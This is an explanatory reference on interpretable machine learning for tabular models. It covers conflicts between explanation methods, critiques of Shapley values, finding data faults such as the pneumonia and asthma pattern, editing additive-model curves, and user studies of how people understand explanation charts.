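The researchers then measured disagreement on several kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees with 50 trees each. Four of their six methods need gradients, which trees don't have, so they could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on the tree models. The two methods disagreed about as much on forests as on boosted trees. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features than on reoffending data with seven. They ran the sampling methods until extra samples made little difference, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

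Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Suppose an applicant has a long history and high debt is their only risk feature. A LIME regression gives short history a positive coefficient because a short history would raise the score. The Shapley value for history is −1.5 because this applicant's history is long. Both numbers are correct despite their opposite signs, so an analyst should check what each method measures before concluding that one has failed.

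When explanations disagree, people often choose between them by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the reoffending data. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose KernelSHAP if it was in the pair. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, whether the explanation matched their intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model will probably look wrong.

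The paper reports that, among the 14 participants who had met the problem at work, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of settling disagreements. Seven participants had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear answer and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but notably few participants proposed a test.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could make reports more consistent, but it changes the model being explained, and agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is right. A model's owner can also design post-hoc explanations to mislead, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on those the owner supplies.

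### Attributions and what-if questions

Users often assume that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the prediction, and that a zero attribution means the feature doesn't matter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

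Three small trees show why. Each uses only the applicant's debt, which is low, medium or high with equal frequency:

| Model | Score at low debt | Score at medium debt | Score at high debt | Attribution for a medium-debt applicant | Effect of cutting debt to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 2 in every model, so debt gets an attribution of zero each time. Nobody could tell from that zero whether paying off debt would help, hurt or do nothing.

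The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average. Linear means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who has to choose between two descriptions of the model near one case, such as "the prediction rises with this feature" and "it falls". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when it is true. In the worst case over all the models allowed, the user can't do better than:

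specificity = 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same.

The theorem assumes that the model could behave in almost any way far from the case. As stated, it doesn't cover tree ensembles, because its proof uses continuous functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent and tree ensembles can't. But the three trees show that ensembles can have the same problem. Extra knowledge about the model helps. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and if the lender has constrained the ensemble so that more debt never lowers the score, model B is impossible.

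Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. They didn't test trees, so the size of the problem for tree ensembles remains unknown.

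One recommended check is to query the model directly. This can take a lot of computation for a neural network: by one estimate, about 20,000 predictions to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes to ten features affect the output. Checking a single feature in a tree ensemble is easy, because the prediction can change only where a tree splits on that feature. If the trees use 200 different income thresholds, 201 predictions cover every score that an applicant could get by changing income alone.

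### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use logic to criticise Shapley values, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They look for sets of features that, when fixed at the applicant's values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. For the loan applicant with high debt, no missed payments and a long history, debt gets a Shapley value of +0.5 but is irrelevant by this definition, because the other two values already guarantee the score of 0.

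A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with two yes-or-no features. It predicts 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise, it predicts 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25. The average prediction is 0.75, and revealing the first feature raises it to 1. If the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and revealing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the earlier gain.

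*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measures how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It checks every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two constant ones. The problem occurred for at least one of the 16 possible inputs in 62% of the functions, but for only about 10% of inputs across all functions. An irrelevant feature had the largest value for 0.16% of inputs. These figures weight all functions and inputs equally, so they don't estimate the rate for ensembles trained on real data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of features, but not that it arises often.

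*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a score is almost bound to mislead people if it gives zero to a critically important feature, even if relevance and attribution measure different things. It adds that early advocates of Shapley values had promised more, including that features with an identical influence would get equal contributions.

The reply correctly describes what Shapley values measure. In the two-feature tree, the second feature's 0.25 is part of a valid comparison with the average case, and Raskutti and colleagues likewise argue that no single definition of importance is correct for every question. But the critics are right that people will misread the numbers. Someone who sees a zero for the first feature will probably conclude that changing it would make no difference, even though changing it is the only way to alter the prediction.

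The critics still use Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) changes what the features are credited for, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes changes to existing software that add almost no running time. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the applicant with high debt only, payments and history get 0.5 each and debt gets 0, as the critics intend. For the applicant with all three features, each gets one third, although paying off the debt would lower the score by 4 and clearing the missed payments by only 2. The new scores identify the relevant features but don't show the size or direction of their effects. For numeric predictions, the user also has to decide how small a change counts as no change.

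Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on XGBoost models for three datasets. They ranked features by each tool's scores, using the size of the SHAP values, and the average similarity of the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. They present this as evidence against SHAP, but scores with different definitions can differ even when both are computed perfectly. If the ensemble is small enough to search, a lender who has to justify a refusal could state which of the applicant's features were enough to guarantee it, and use Shapley values only to show how the applicant differs from the average.

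## Using explanations to find faults in data and models

People often discover that a model has learned something harmful when an accurate explanation of it looks wrong to someone who knows the subject. The best-known case is a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A readable curve exposed the problem, but later experiments suggest that many data scientists overlook such faults even when they have the right chart.

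### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same kind of data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned this too. They knew ways to correct for asthma but worried that nobody could tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

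Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to these records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model of the type that InterpretML later implemented as the EBM. The data had 46 features for 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model used 46 single-feature terms and 10 terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce performance here.

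The asthma term again lowered the risk, but this time it was visible in the graph. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that kept them alive.

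Asthma was only one of several odd patterns:

| Feature | What the curve showed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk | Fast, intensive treatment |
| Chronic lung disease, history of chest pain | Lower risk | Possibly the same |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Lower risk at a value of 0 | Records used 0 when nobody had ordered the test, often because the patient seemed healthy |
| Heart rate | No change between 40 and 120 | No patient had a recorded value in this range, because records used 0 for normal rates |
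| Age | Jumps at 67 and 86, and a drop above 100 | Perhaps retirement and insurance at 67; the other two may be chance |

The 1990s team didn't know about the chest pain pattern because the rule-learning program had found no rule for it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the AAAS abstract of a later talk, the old neural network had probably learned it too. If the team had corrected only the asthma problem, it could have put a dangerous model into use.

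Whether a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

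### Editing a curve

An EBM stores each term as a lookup table, so a user can edit one term without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Zeroing a term doesn't bias the model's overall risk, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

A SHAP dependence plot might reveal the same pattern in a tree ensemble, but the team would have no single asthma term to change, because the effect would be spread over many splits in many trees. They would have to change the data or the training instead. For neural networks, Caruana and colleagues list three options: leave out the patients with asthma, drop the asthma column, or relabel these patients as deaths. They warn that relabeling confuses receiving care with dying. Boosting programs also offer a constraint that stops asthma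 from ever lowering the prediction.

GAM Changer lets users edit additive models without writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with models exported from InterpretML. The user selects part of a curve and drags it, levels it, draws a straight line across it, or makes it rise or fall steadily. For the last of these, the program finds the steadily rising or falling curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many cases share. It records every edit with a note on the reason, lets the user undo any of them, and requires the user to confirm them all before saving.

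A physician on the team used GAM Changer on a model that predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis, trained on 26,564 patients. The risk curve for body temperature peaked near 96°F, but there is no medical reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled this dip so that children in that range wouldn't seem healthier than they were, and then removed several smaller dips at higher temperatures.

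These edits are plausible, but accuracy on held-out data can't confirm them. GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, which helps catch careless changes. However, the held-out patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so a model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma scores well on them, and correcting it will probably lower the score. To test the asthma edit, researchers would need to know what happens to patients with asthma who don't get intensive care, and a hospital can't ethically withhold care to find out. The edit therefore relies on the editor's medical judgement, which is a good reason to record that judgement and have someone else review it. Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer found it easy to use, but that doesn't show whether edited models lead to better decisions.

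### Editing one of several correlated features

An edit can fail because other features carry the same effect. Suppose the hospital's records also include inhaler prescriptions, and exactly the same patients have asthma and an inhaler. If intensive care lowers these patients' log odds of death by 0.6, an EBM's small training steps will give about −0.3 to each feature. The possible repairs then work out as follows:

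| Repair | Asthma | Inhaler | Total for a patient with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Redraw the asthma term as +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Drop the asthma column and retrain | – | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The last repair is the worst because it removes the evidence of the problem without changing any prediction. The same can happen in a tree ensemble, whether the team drops the column or constrains the direction of its effect. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of correlated features that stay in the model.

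Pair terms can also cause errors when someone edits a model. In the EBM for the loan score, the pair term for debt and history cancels the effect of the debt curve for applicants with a long history. If an editor set only the debt curve to zero, the pair term would remain, and high debt would lower these applicants' risk scores by 2 points.

GAM Changer helps users find correlated features. When a user selects part of a curve, the tool compares the affected cases with the whole training set and lists the features whose distributions differ most. In the hospital example, inhaler prescriptions would be near the top. The list can also show that an edit mainly affects one group, as when an edit for very old patients affects more women than men because women live longer. But it doesn't show how much each feature contributes to the unwanted effect. The safest check is to change all the related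 features together for real patients and look at the total change in the prediction.

### Can data scientists find planted faults?

In the pneumonia case, the researchers already knew about the asthma problem and were looking for others like it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists without such prior knowledge would notice faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work and identified six common issues. They then built these issues into a task using the 1994 census data on income.

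Eleven other data scientists from the company each received a notebook with the data, a trained model, explanation charts and a short tutorial. Six used InterpretML's additive model. The other five used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model. The two models had similar accuracies on test data, 0.907 and 0.904. The participants explored freely and then answered ten questions, six of which concerned the built-in issues:

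| Issue | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the true age | 4 of 11 |
| Change over time | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
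| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | How could the model be improved, given 20 of its errors? | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six issues on average. This overstates how well they found faults in the data, because two of the issues were matters of judgement, and most participants found those. The counts for the other four add up to 11, or an average of one per person. The questions also directed participants to the right place, for instance by asking about the relationship between age and income, and any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as noticing the issue.

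Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and how reasonable the explanations were at 5.0. The false ages produced a spike at 38. One participant saw it, admitted to not knowing the reason, and concluded that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. Another ran a separate test on the same faulty data and took the matching result as confirmation. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the charts because they found them unclear.

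### The survey with scrambled explanations

Eleven people are too few for a comparison of tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. Each person saw charts from one tool, in either a normal or a scrambled version. The scrambled charts had rearranged feature names, so the least important features appeared to be the most important. The four groups were:

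- 49 people with normal charts from the additive model
- 51 with scrambled charts from the additive model
- 51 with normal SHAP charts
- 46 with scrambled SHAP charts

The researchers had registered their main comparisons in advance:

| Outcome | Additive model compared with SHAP | Scrambled compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | Higher | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No difference |
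| Mental workload | Lower | No difference |
| Belief that the model was reasonable | Lower with scrambled charts, no difference with normal ones | Lower |
| Belief that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Stated suspicions about the data, model or tool | No difference | No difference |
| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | No difference | No difference |

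("No difference" means no statistically significant difference.)

Reading accuracy unsurprisingly stayed the same, because someone can correctly read the third-highest bar of a nonsensical chart. More worryingly, people who saw scrambled charts had less faith in the model but were no more likely to voice a suspicion or rate the model as unready. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it as ready to deploy. When asked what the score on each chart measured, only 5.6% described it accurately for the local explanations and 1.9% for the global ones, while about half showed no understanding.

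People with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative and worth testing further.

The study doesn't establish that InterpretML's charts are better than SHAP's. Each tool explained a different model, because producing SHAP explanations for the additive model would have taken too much computation. The advantage could therefore come from the model's simpler form, the design of the charts, or both. Three of the six authors (Nori, Jenkins and Caruana) also created InterpretML. Registering the analyses in advance made it harder to pick favourable ones, but a comparison by an independent team would be more convincing. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the charts helped or hurt.

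*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis, used a similar design with data scientists at the bank ING. They too sometimes failed to make full use of the tools, and unclear charts led them to rely on intuition. Some wanted to discuss the explanations with colleagues in other roles before trusting them.

### Why people trust the charts too readily

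Kaur went on to lead an experiment that did include a comparison group. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, start from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so stop looking once an answer seems good enough. They expected ready-made charts to encourage this and interactive tools to counteract it. They gave 119 practitioners the census data with two of the earlier faults, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model:

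| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| EBM charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard, with an EBM | 22 | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool, with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

All four groups with explanation tools did significantly worse than the group without them, and finished in a quarter of the time or less. The interactive tools took more effort than the static charts but didn't improve the answers. Participants complained about the number of buttons and options.

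The scores are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would give 40%. The researchers also point out that people with tools often chose answers that were merely plausible. But three of the five options were merely plausible, so guessing would lead people to choose one 60% of the time, and the four groups did so 55% to 65% of the time. The counts therefore can't show whether people hurried by settling for a good-enough answer or by guessing.

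The comparison group also had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for feature importances and for the raw numbers behind partial dependence, and one optional hint contained a chart explaining a single prediction. Participants in this group had to run or write code to get most of this, and read more documentation than the other participants. So the experiment is evidence against giving people finished charts, but it doesn't show that people do better without explanations.

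Experience made people slightly less likely to pick the answer that looked most obvious on the chart, but didn't otherwise stop them from settling for a plausible one. People who gave better answers tended to be less confident and more suspicious that the data contained errors. This correlation doesn't show that making people doubtful would improve their work, but it does mean that a confident reviewer hasn't necessarily reviewed carefully.

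Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger data from the *Titanic*. The novices based their whole account of the data on the SHAP charts and rarely checked it in another way. The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP as one check among several. On ten questions afterwards, novices averaged 81% and experts 74%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. When a chart revealed a possible problem in the data or the model, several experts mistakenly blamed SHAP and trusted it less, and only two realised that it had worked as intended.

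Over-trust and distrust can therefore both lead people to skip checking the data. A novice accepts the spike at age 38 as a fact about income, an expert dismisses it as a quirk of SHAP, and neither looks at the records of the 38-year-olds.

### Language models as readers of curves

A language model could review every curve, which is tedious for a person, and draw on background knowledge of medicine, lending and other fields. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* and released their software as TalkToEBM. The program converts each curve of an EBM into text that lists the value for each interval. It prompts the language model to describe the curve before answering specific questions, then combines the descriptions into a summary of the whole EBM. Working one curve at a time kept the text short. The full pneumonia model took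 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while no single curve took more than 2,345.

They compared two of OpenAI's models from 2023 on basic reading tasks:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

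GPT-4 also described 9 of 50 other curves as steadily rising or falling when they weren't, although most nearly were. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the error counts are out of date. A few lines of ordinary code can do all three tasks perfectly. A language model is more useful for judging whether a pattern makes sense.

Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for surprises in the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk fell at very high levels, where a doctor would expect it to rise. It suggested there might be too few such patients, or they might receive more aggressive care, the same mechanism as in the asthma case. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. This is a single example, and GPT-4's training data may have included discussion of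 the pneumonia model, which several papers describe.

A language model may also describe the expected pattern instead of what the curve shows. Bordt and colleagues tested for this by swapping the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and called the result counterintuitive. Its descriptions also matched the curves when the researchers inverted an entire model of iris flowers. They describe this evidence as far from conclusive, and advise treating the answers as suggestions for a human expert to verify.

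Before relying on a language model to review curves, a team can routinely test it by planting a few faults in copies of the team's own curves and counting how many the model detects. The test should also include some normal curves, because a model that flags every curve wastes as much time as one that misses faults.

### An order for the search

These findings suggest starting with the data and turning to the charts only after writing down what they ought to show:

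1. **Write down expectations.** For each important feature, someone who knows the subject notes whether it should raise or lower the prediction, and what decision the model will support. A spike is harder to explain away if the reviewer has already predicted a smooth curve.
2. **Check the data with code.** Simple counts will reveal an age that is far too common, three names for one employer, a column that repeats another, or a heart rate of 0. In the 2020 study, ten of eleven people missed the duplicate employer names while using explanation charts.
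3. **Read every curve.** If the team plans to use a tree ensemble, it can train an EBM on the same data as a second view. The reviewer looks for unexpected directions, spikes at single values, ranges without data and jumps at round numbers, which Caruana says almost always come from human behaviour or policy. A language model can suggest further candidates.
4. **Confirm each pattern in the model that will be used.** An ensemble may not share the EBM's fault, or may have others. Changing the suspicious feature in real cases and recalculating the predictions settles this without relying on attributions.
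5. **Trace the pattern to its cause.** The reviewer looks at the records behind it and asks the people who collected them. Retraining on different samples helps to identify patterns that are due to chance.
6. **Repair the cause if possible.** Recording errors call for corrected data and a new model. If the data correctly record the effects of past treatment, the team may have to edit a term or constrain the model, after checking correlated features and pair terms.
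7. **Test the repair on the affected cases.** Their predictions should move in the intended direction. Overall accuracy may fall, and the team should decide beforehand how much of a fall it would accept.

Someone other than the model's builder should do at least part of the search. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and distinguished between model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Breakers are suited to this work, particularly if they know how the data were produced. For example, a nurse who has admitted patients with asthma could probably have explained the pneumonia curve sooner than a data scientist.

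## Testing whether people understand the model better

In Kaur and colleagues' first study, data scientists overlooked most of the faults in the data but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do. Researchers often use "understanding" or "interpretability" for any of four measures. They ask people to predict the model's output, to answer questions with known answers, to rate how well they understand, or to choose the display they prefer. An explanation can improve results on one measure without improving them on the others.

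### How to run each measure

| Measure | Example question about the loan score | Result to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What score will the model give this applicant? | Average distance from the real score | May test arithmetic |
| Comprehension | If this applicant's history were short, would debt matter more? | Share of correct answers, compared with guessing | Depends on which questions the researcher picks |
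| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand this score, from 1 to 7? | Average rating, alongside the same people's correct answers | People can be confident and wrong |
| Preference | Which of these two charts do you understand better? | Share of choices for each chart | The preferred chart may mislead |

In a prediction test, which researchers also call simulation, participants first see practice cases with the explanation and the model's output. They then guess the model's output for new cases. In the loan example, someone who had learned only that the average score is 2 would be off by 1.5 points on average. Someone who had learned the three single-feature curves perfectly would still be off by 1 point, and only someone who knew how debt and history combine would be right every time. If the explanations are TreeSHAP charts, the researcher should remove them from the test cases,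 because the bars add up to the prediction and participants could find the answer by addition.

Comprehension questions need an answer key that comes from the model itself. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people read scrambled charts as accurately as normal ones, so reading a chart correctly doesn't show that someone knows what the model does. For some questions, the right answer should be "can't tell from the explanation", to catch people who read too much into a chart.

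Ratings and preferences are quicker to collect. Researchers can ask for a confidence rating after every comprehension question to check whether confident people are right more often. In a preference test, the two displays should explain the same prediction and appear in random order, and the analysis has to account for the same person making several choices.

All these tests need a comparison group that sees the same model with a different explanation or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in correct answers to a single question, a researcher needs about 170 people per group. Asking each person several questions reduces that number, but not to the handful of participants in some of the studies below.

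### Predicting what a model will output

The largest experiments on prediction are several years old and used linear models instead of trees. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on the prices of New York apartments. The first had 1,250 people in five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients, and the fifth had no model.

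Participants who were given a model first saw ten practice apartments with the model's prediction and the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict before seeing its prediction. With one exception, which they analysed separately, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between groups came from the display.

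People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its output best. The gap between them and the other three groups was about 12 times its standard error, and it appeared again when 750 new people did the task with prices at a tenth of the New York level. They did better partly because the display gave them a formula. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so a participant with a calculator could have predicted its output almost exactly.

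In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients predicted worst, even worse than people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result repeated. They suspect information overload. A linear model with eight features is simpler than almost any model this reference covers. An EBM with 30 curves and a dozen pair tables might cause the same problem, so displaying all of it may not help.

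Being able to predict a model's output is also different from being able to tell when that output is wrong. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million, far too high. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed that the model would give a lower price, apparently because they expected it to account for the odd layout. They were wrong about the model, but their own estimates of the price were more sensible than those of people who had seen the coefficients.

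A pilot for the third experiment showed that people can learn a simple model without being asked to. Participants who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients on earlier apartments began to give first estimates close to its prediction for the next one, before seeing that prediction. The researchers then changed the design to collect every participant's first estimates before introducing the model. Other studies that measure what an explanation adds should also collect first estimates this early.

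Ratings were less dependable than the prediction scores. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. There was no significant difference in the second experiment.

### Reading more than the explanation says

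Global explanations describe a whole model and local explanations describe single predictions, so a study that compares them has to check whether people notice the difference. Chromik and colleagues found that people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions and overestimated how much they had learned. In the loan example, someone making this mistake would see 1.5 points for high debt on one applicant's chart and conclude that debt adds 1.5 points for everyone.

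Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for such errors in both directions. They recruited 200 adults in Britain, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed each one four explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree. The models predicted the risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each explanation came with two statements, only one of which could be judged from the explanation. Participants marked each statement as true, false or impossible to infer.

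| Explanation | Scope | Correct on the statement it settled | Saw that it didn't settle the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance chart | Global | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions as two features vary | Local | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual sentence | Local | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Global | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures are worked out from the coefficients of the researchers' regression.)

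Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, and for three of the four explanations, people did worse than that at recognising that they couldn't tell. After seeing an importance chart, many agreed or disagreed that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, although the chart didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. Charts of mean absolute SHAP values can lead to the same mistake. After seeing the map, many judged whether its two features were the most important of the seven, although the map didn't show this.

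Neither scope was better overall, since one local explanation got the highest score in the table's third column and the other got one of the lowest. Half the participants judged the statement about the model itself correctly, which is no better than guessing between true and false. Lay readers may therefore not understand a small tree or a formula that is presented to them as transparent, although Bastani and colleagues' graduate students read a 31-node tree well.

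Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading. Counterfactuals misled fewer people than the other three did, but the importance chart and the map were not significantly worse than the model itself. They also had to write different statements for each explanation, so some of the gaps may be due to harder statements. The low scores in the last column are more convincing than the ranking.

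On statements that the explanation settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On statements it didn't settle, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who were right, both with the importance chart and with the model itself. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits on the display. For an importance chart, this could be a note that the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. They didn't test whether such a note works.

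Newer work outside tabular data shows a similar gap between confidence and performance. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 455 people tasks with heatmaps that explained an image classifier. Average accuracy was 51%, while average confidence was 73%. Participants could hardly tell when a positive answer was right. They gave one for 70% of the items where it was correct and 67% of the items where it was wrong.

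### How complicated a curve looks

Researchers have tried to predict, from shape alone, how hard an additive model's curve is to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,120 curves from three kinds of additive model trained on 20 datasets, and picked 144 of them to cover a wide range of shapes. They removed the feature names and gave all the curves the same axes. Of 83 people recruited online, 57 got a perfect score on a short test of reading line graphs. These 57 practised reading values off curves and then rated the mental effort each curve required on a nine-point scale.

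The best predictor was the number of kinks, which the researchers define as the number of local peaks and troughs. A straight-line fit to this count explained 73.2% of the variance in the curves' average ratings. Using the logarithm raised the figure to 86.4%:

rated effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The first kink adds almost 1 point to the predicted rating, while the twelfth adds about 0.1. A curve with 4 kinks gets 3.9, one with 6 gets 4.4, and one with 50 gets 7.1. By this measure, an analyst choosing between the first two curves could ignore the difference in effort and pick the more accurate model.

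The 86.4% is for ratings averaged over at least 12 people, and individuals are harder to predict. When participants saw two curves and chose the more demanding one, the formula agreed with them 75% of the time, disagreed 16% of the time and otherwise gave a tie. Even the average human rating agreed with only 80% of the choices. Kinks also predicted the ratings only slightly better than an older measure, the number of stretches between changes of trend, which explained 85.7% of the variance.

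This study measured how much effort people felt it took to read a curve. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values on the curves that the formula rated as harder, which suggests that the ratings are somewhat related to comprehension. But participants judged one curve at a time without knowing which feature it described, whereas someone reviewing a real EBM knows what the features mean and has to combine many curves.

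Reducing kinks can also remove information. The false ages in Kaur and colleagues' census data produced a spike at 38, and a spike on a rising curve adds one peak and one trough. Smoothing out the spike would make the curve easier to read but hide the fault in the data. An analyst should therefore use the kink count to choose between equally accurate models, and check the unsmoothed curve before deciding that a kink is noise.

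If people differ in what they find readable, each could be given a different version of the model. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested this with 108 people who had management experience. They trained 92 EBMs that predicted bike rentals about equally well but differed in their features, the number of pair terms, the detail of the curves and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. Everyone rated a series of these models for helpfulness. A program used the ratings to choose a final model for 53 people, and the other 55 got one at random.

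The program ended up with 44 different models for 53 people, but giving each person one of 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones. The count is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' claim that one model doesn't suit everyone. Better evidence is that participants consistently disagreed about some settings. For example, some consistently approved of forcing both the temperature and wind-speed curves to move in one direction, while others consistently disapproved.

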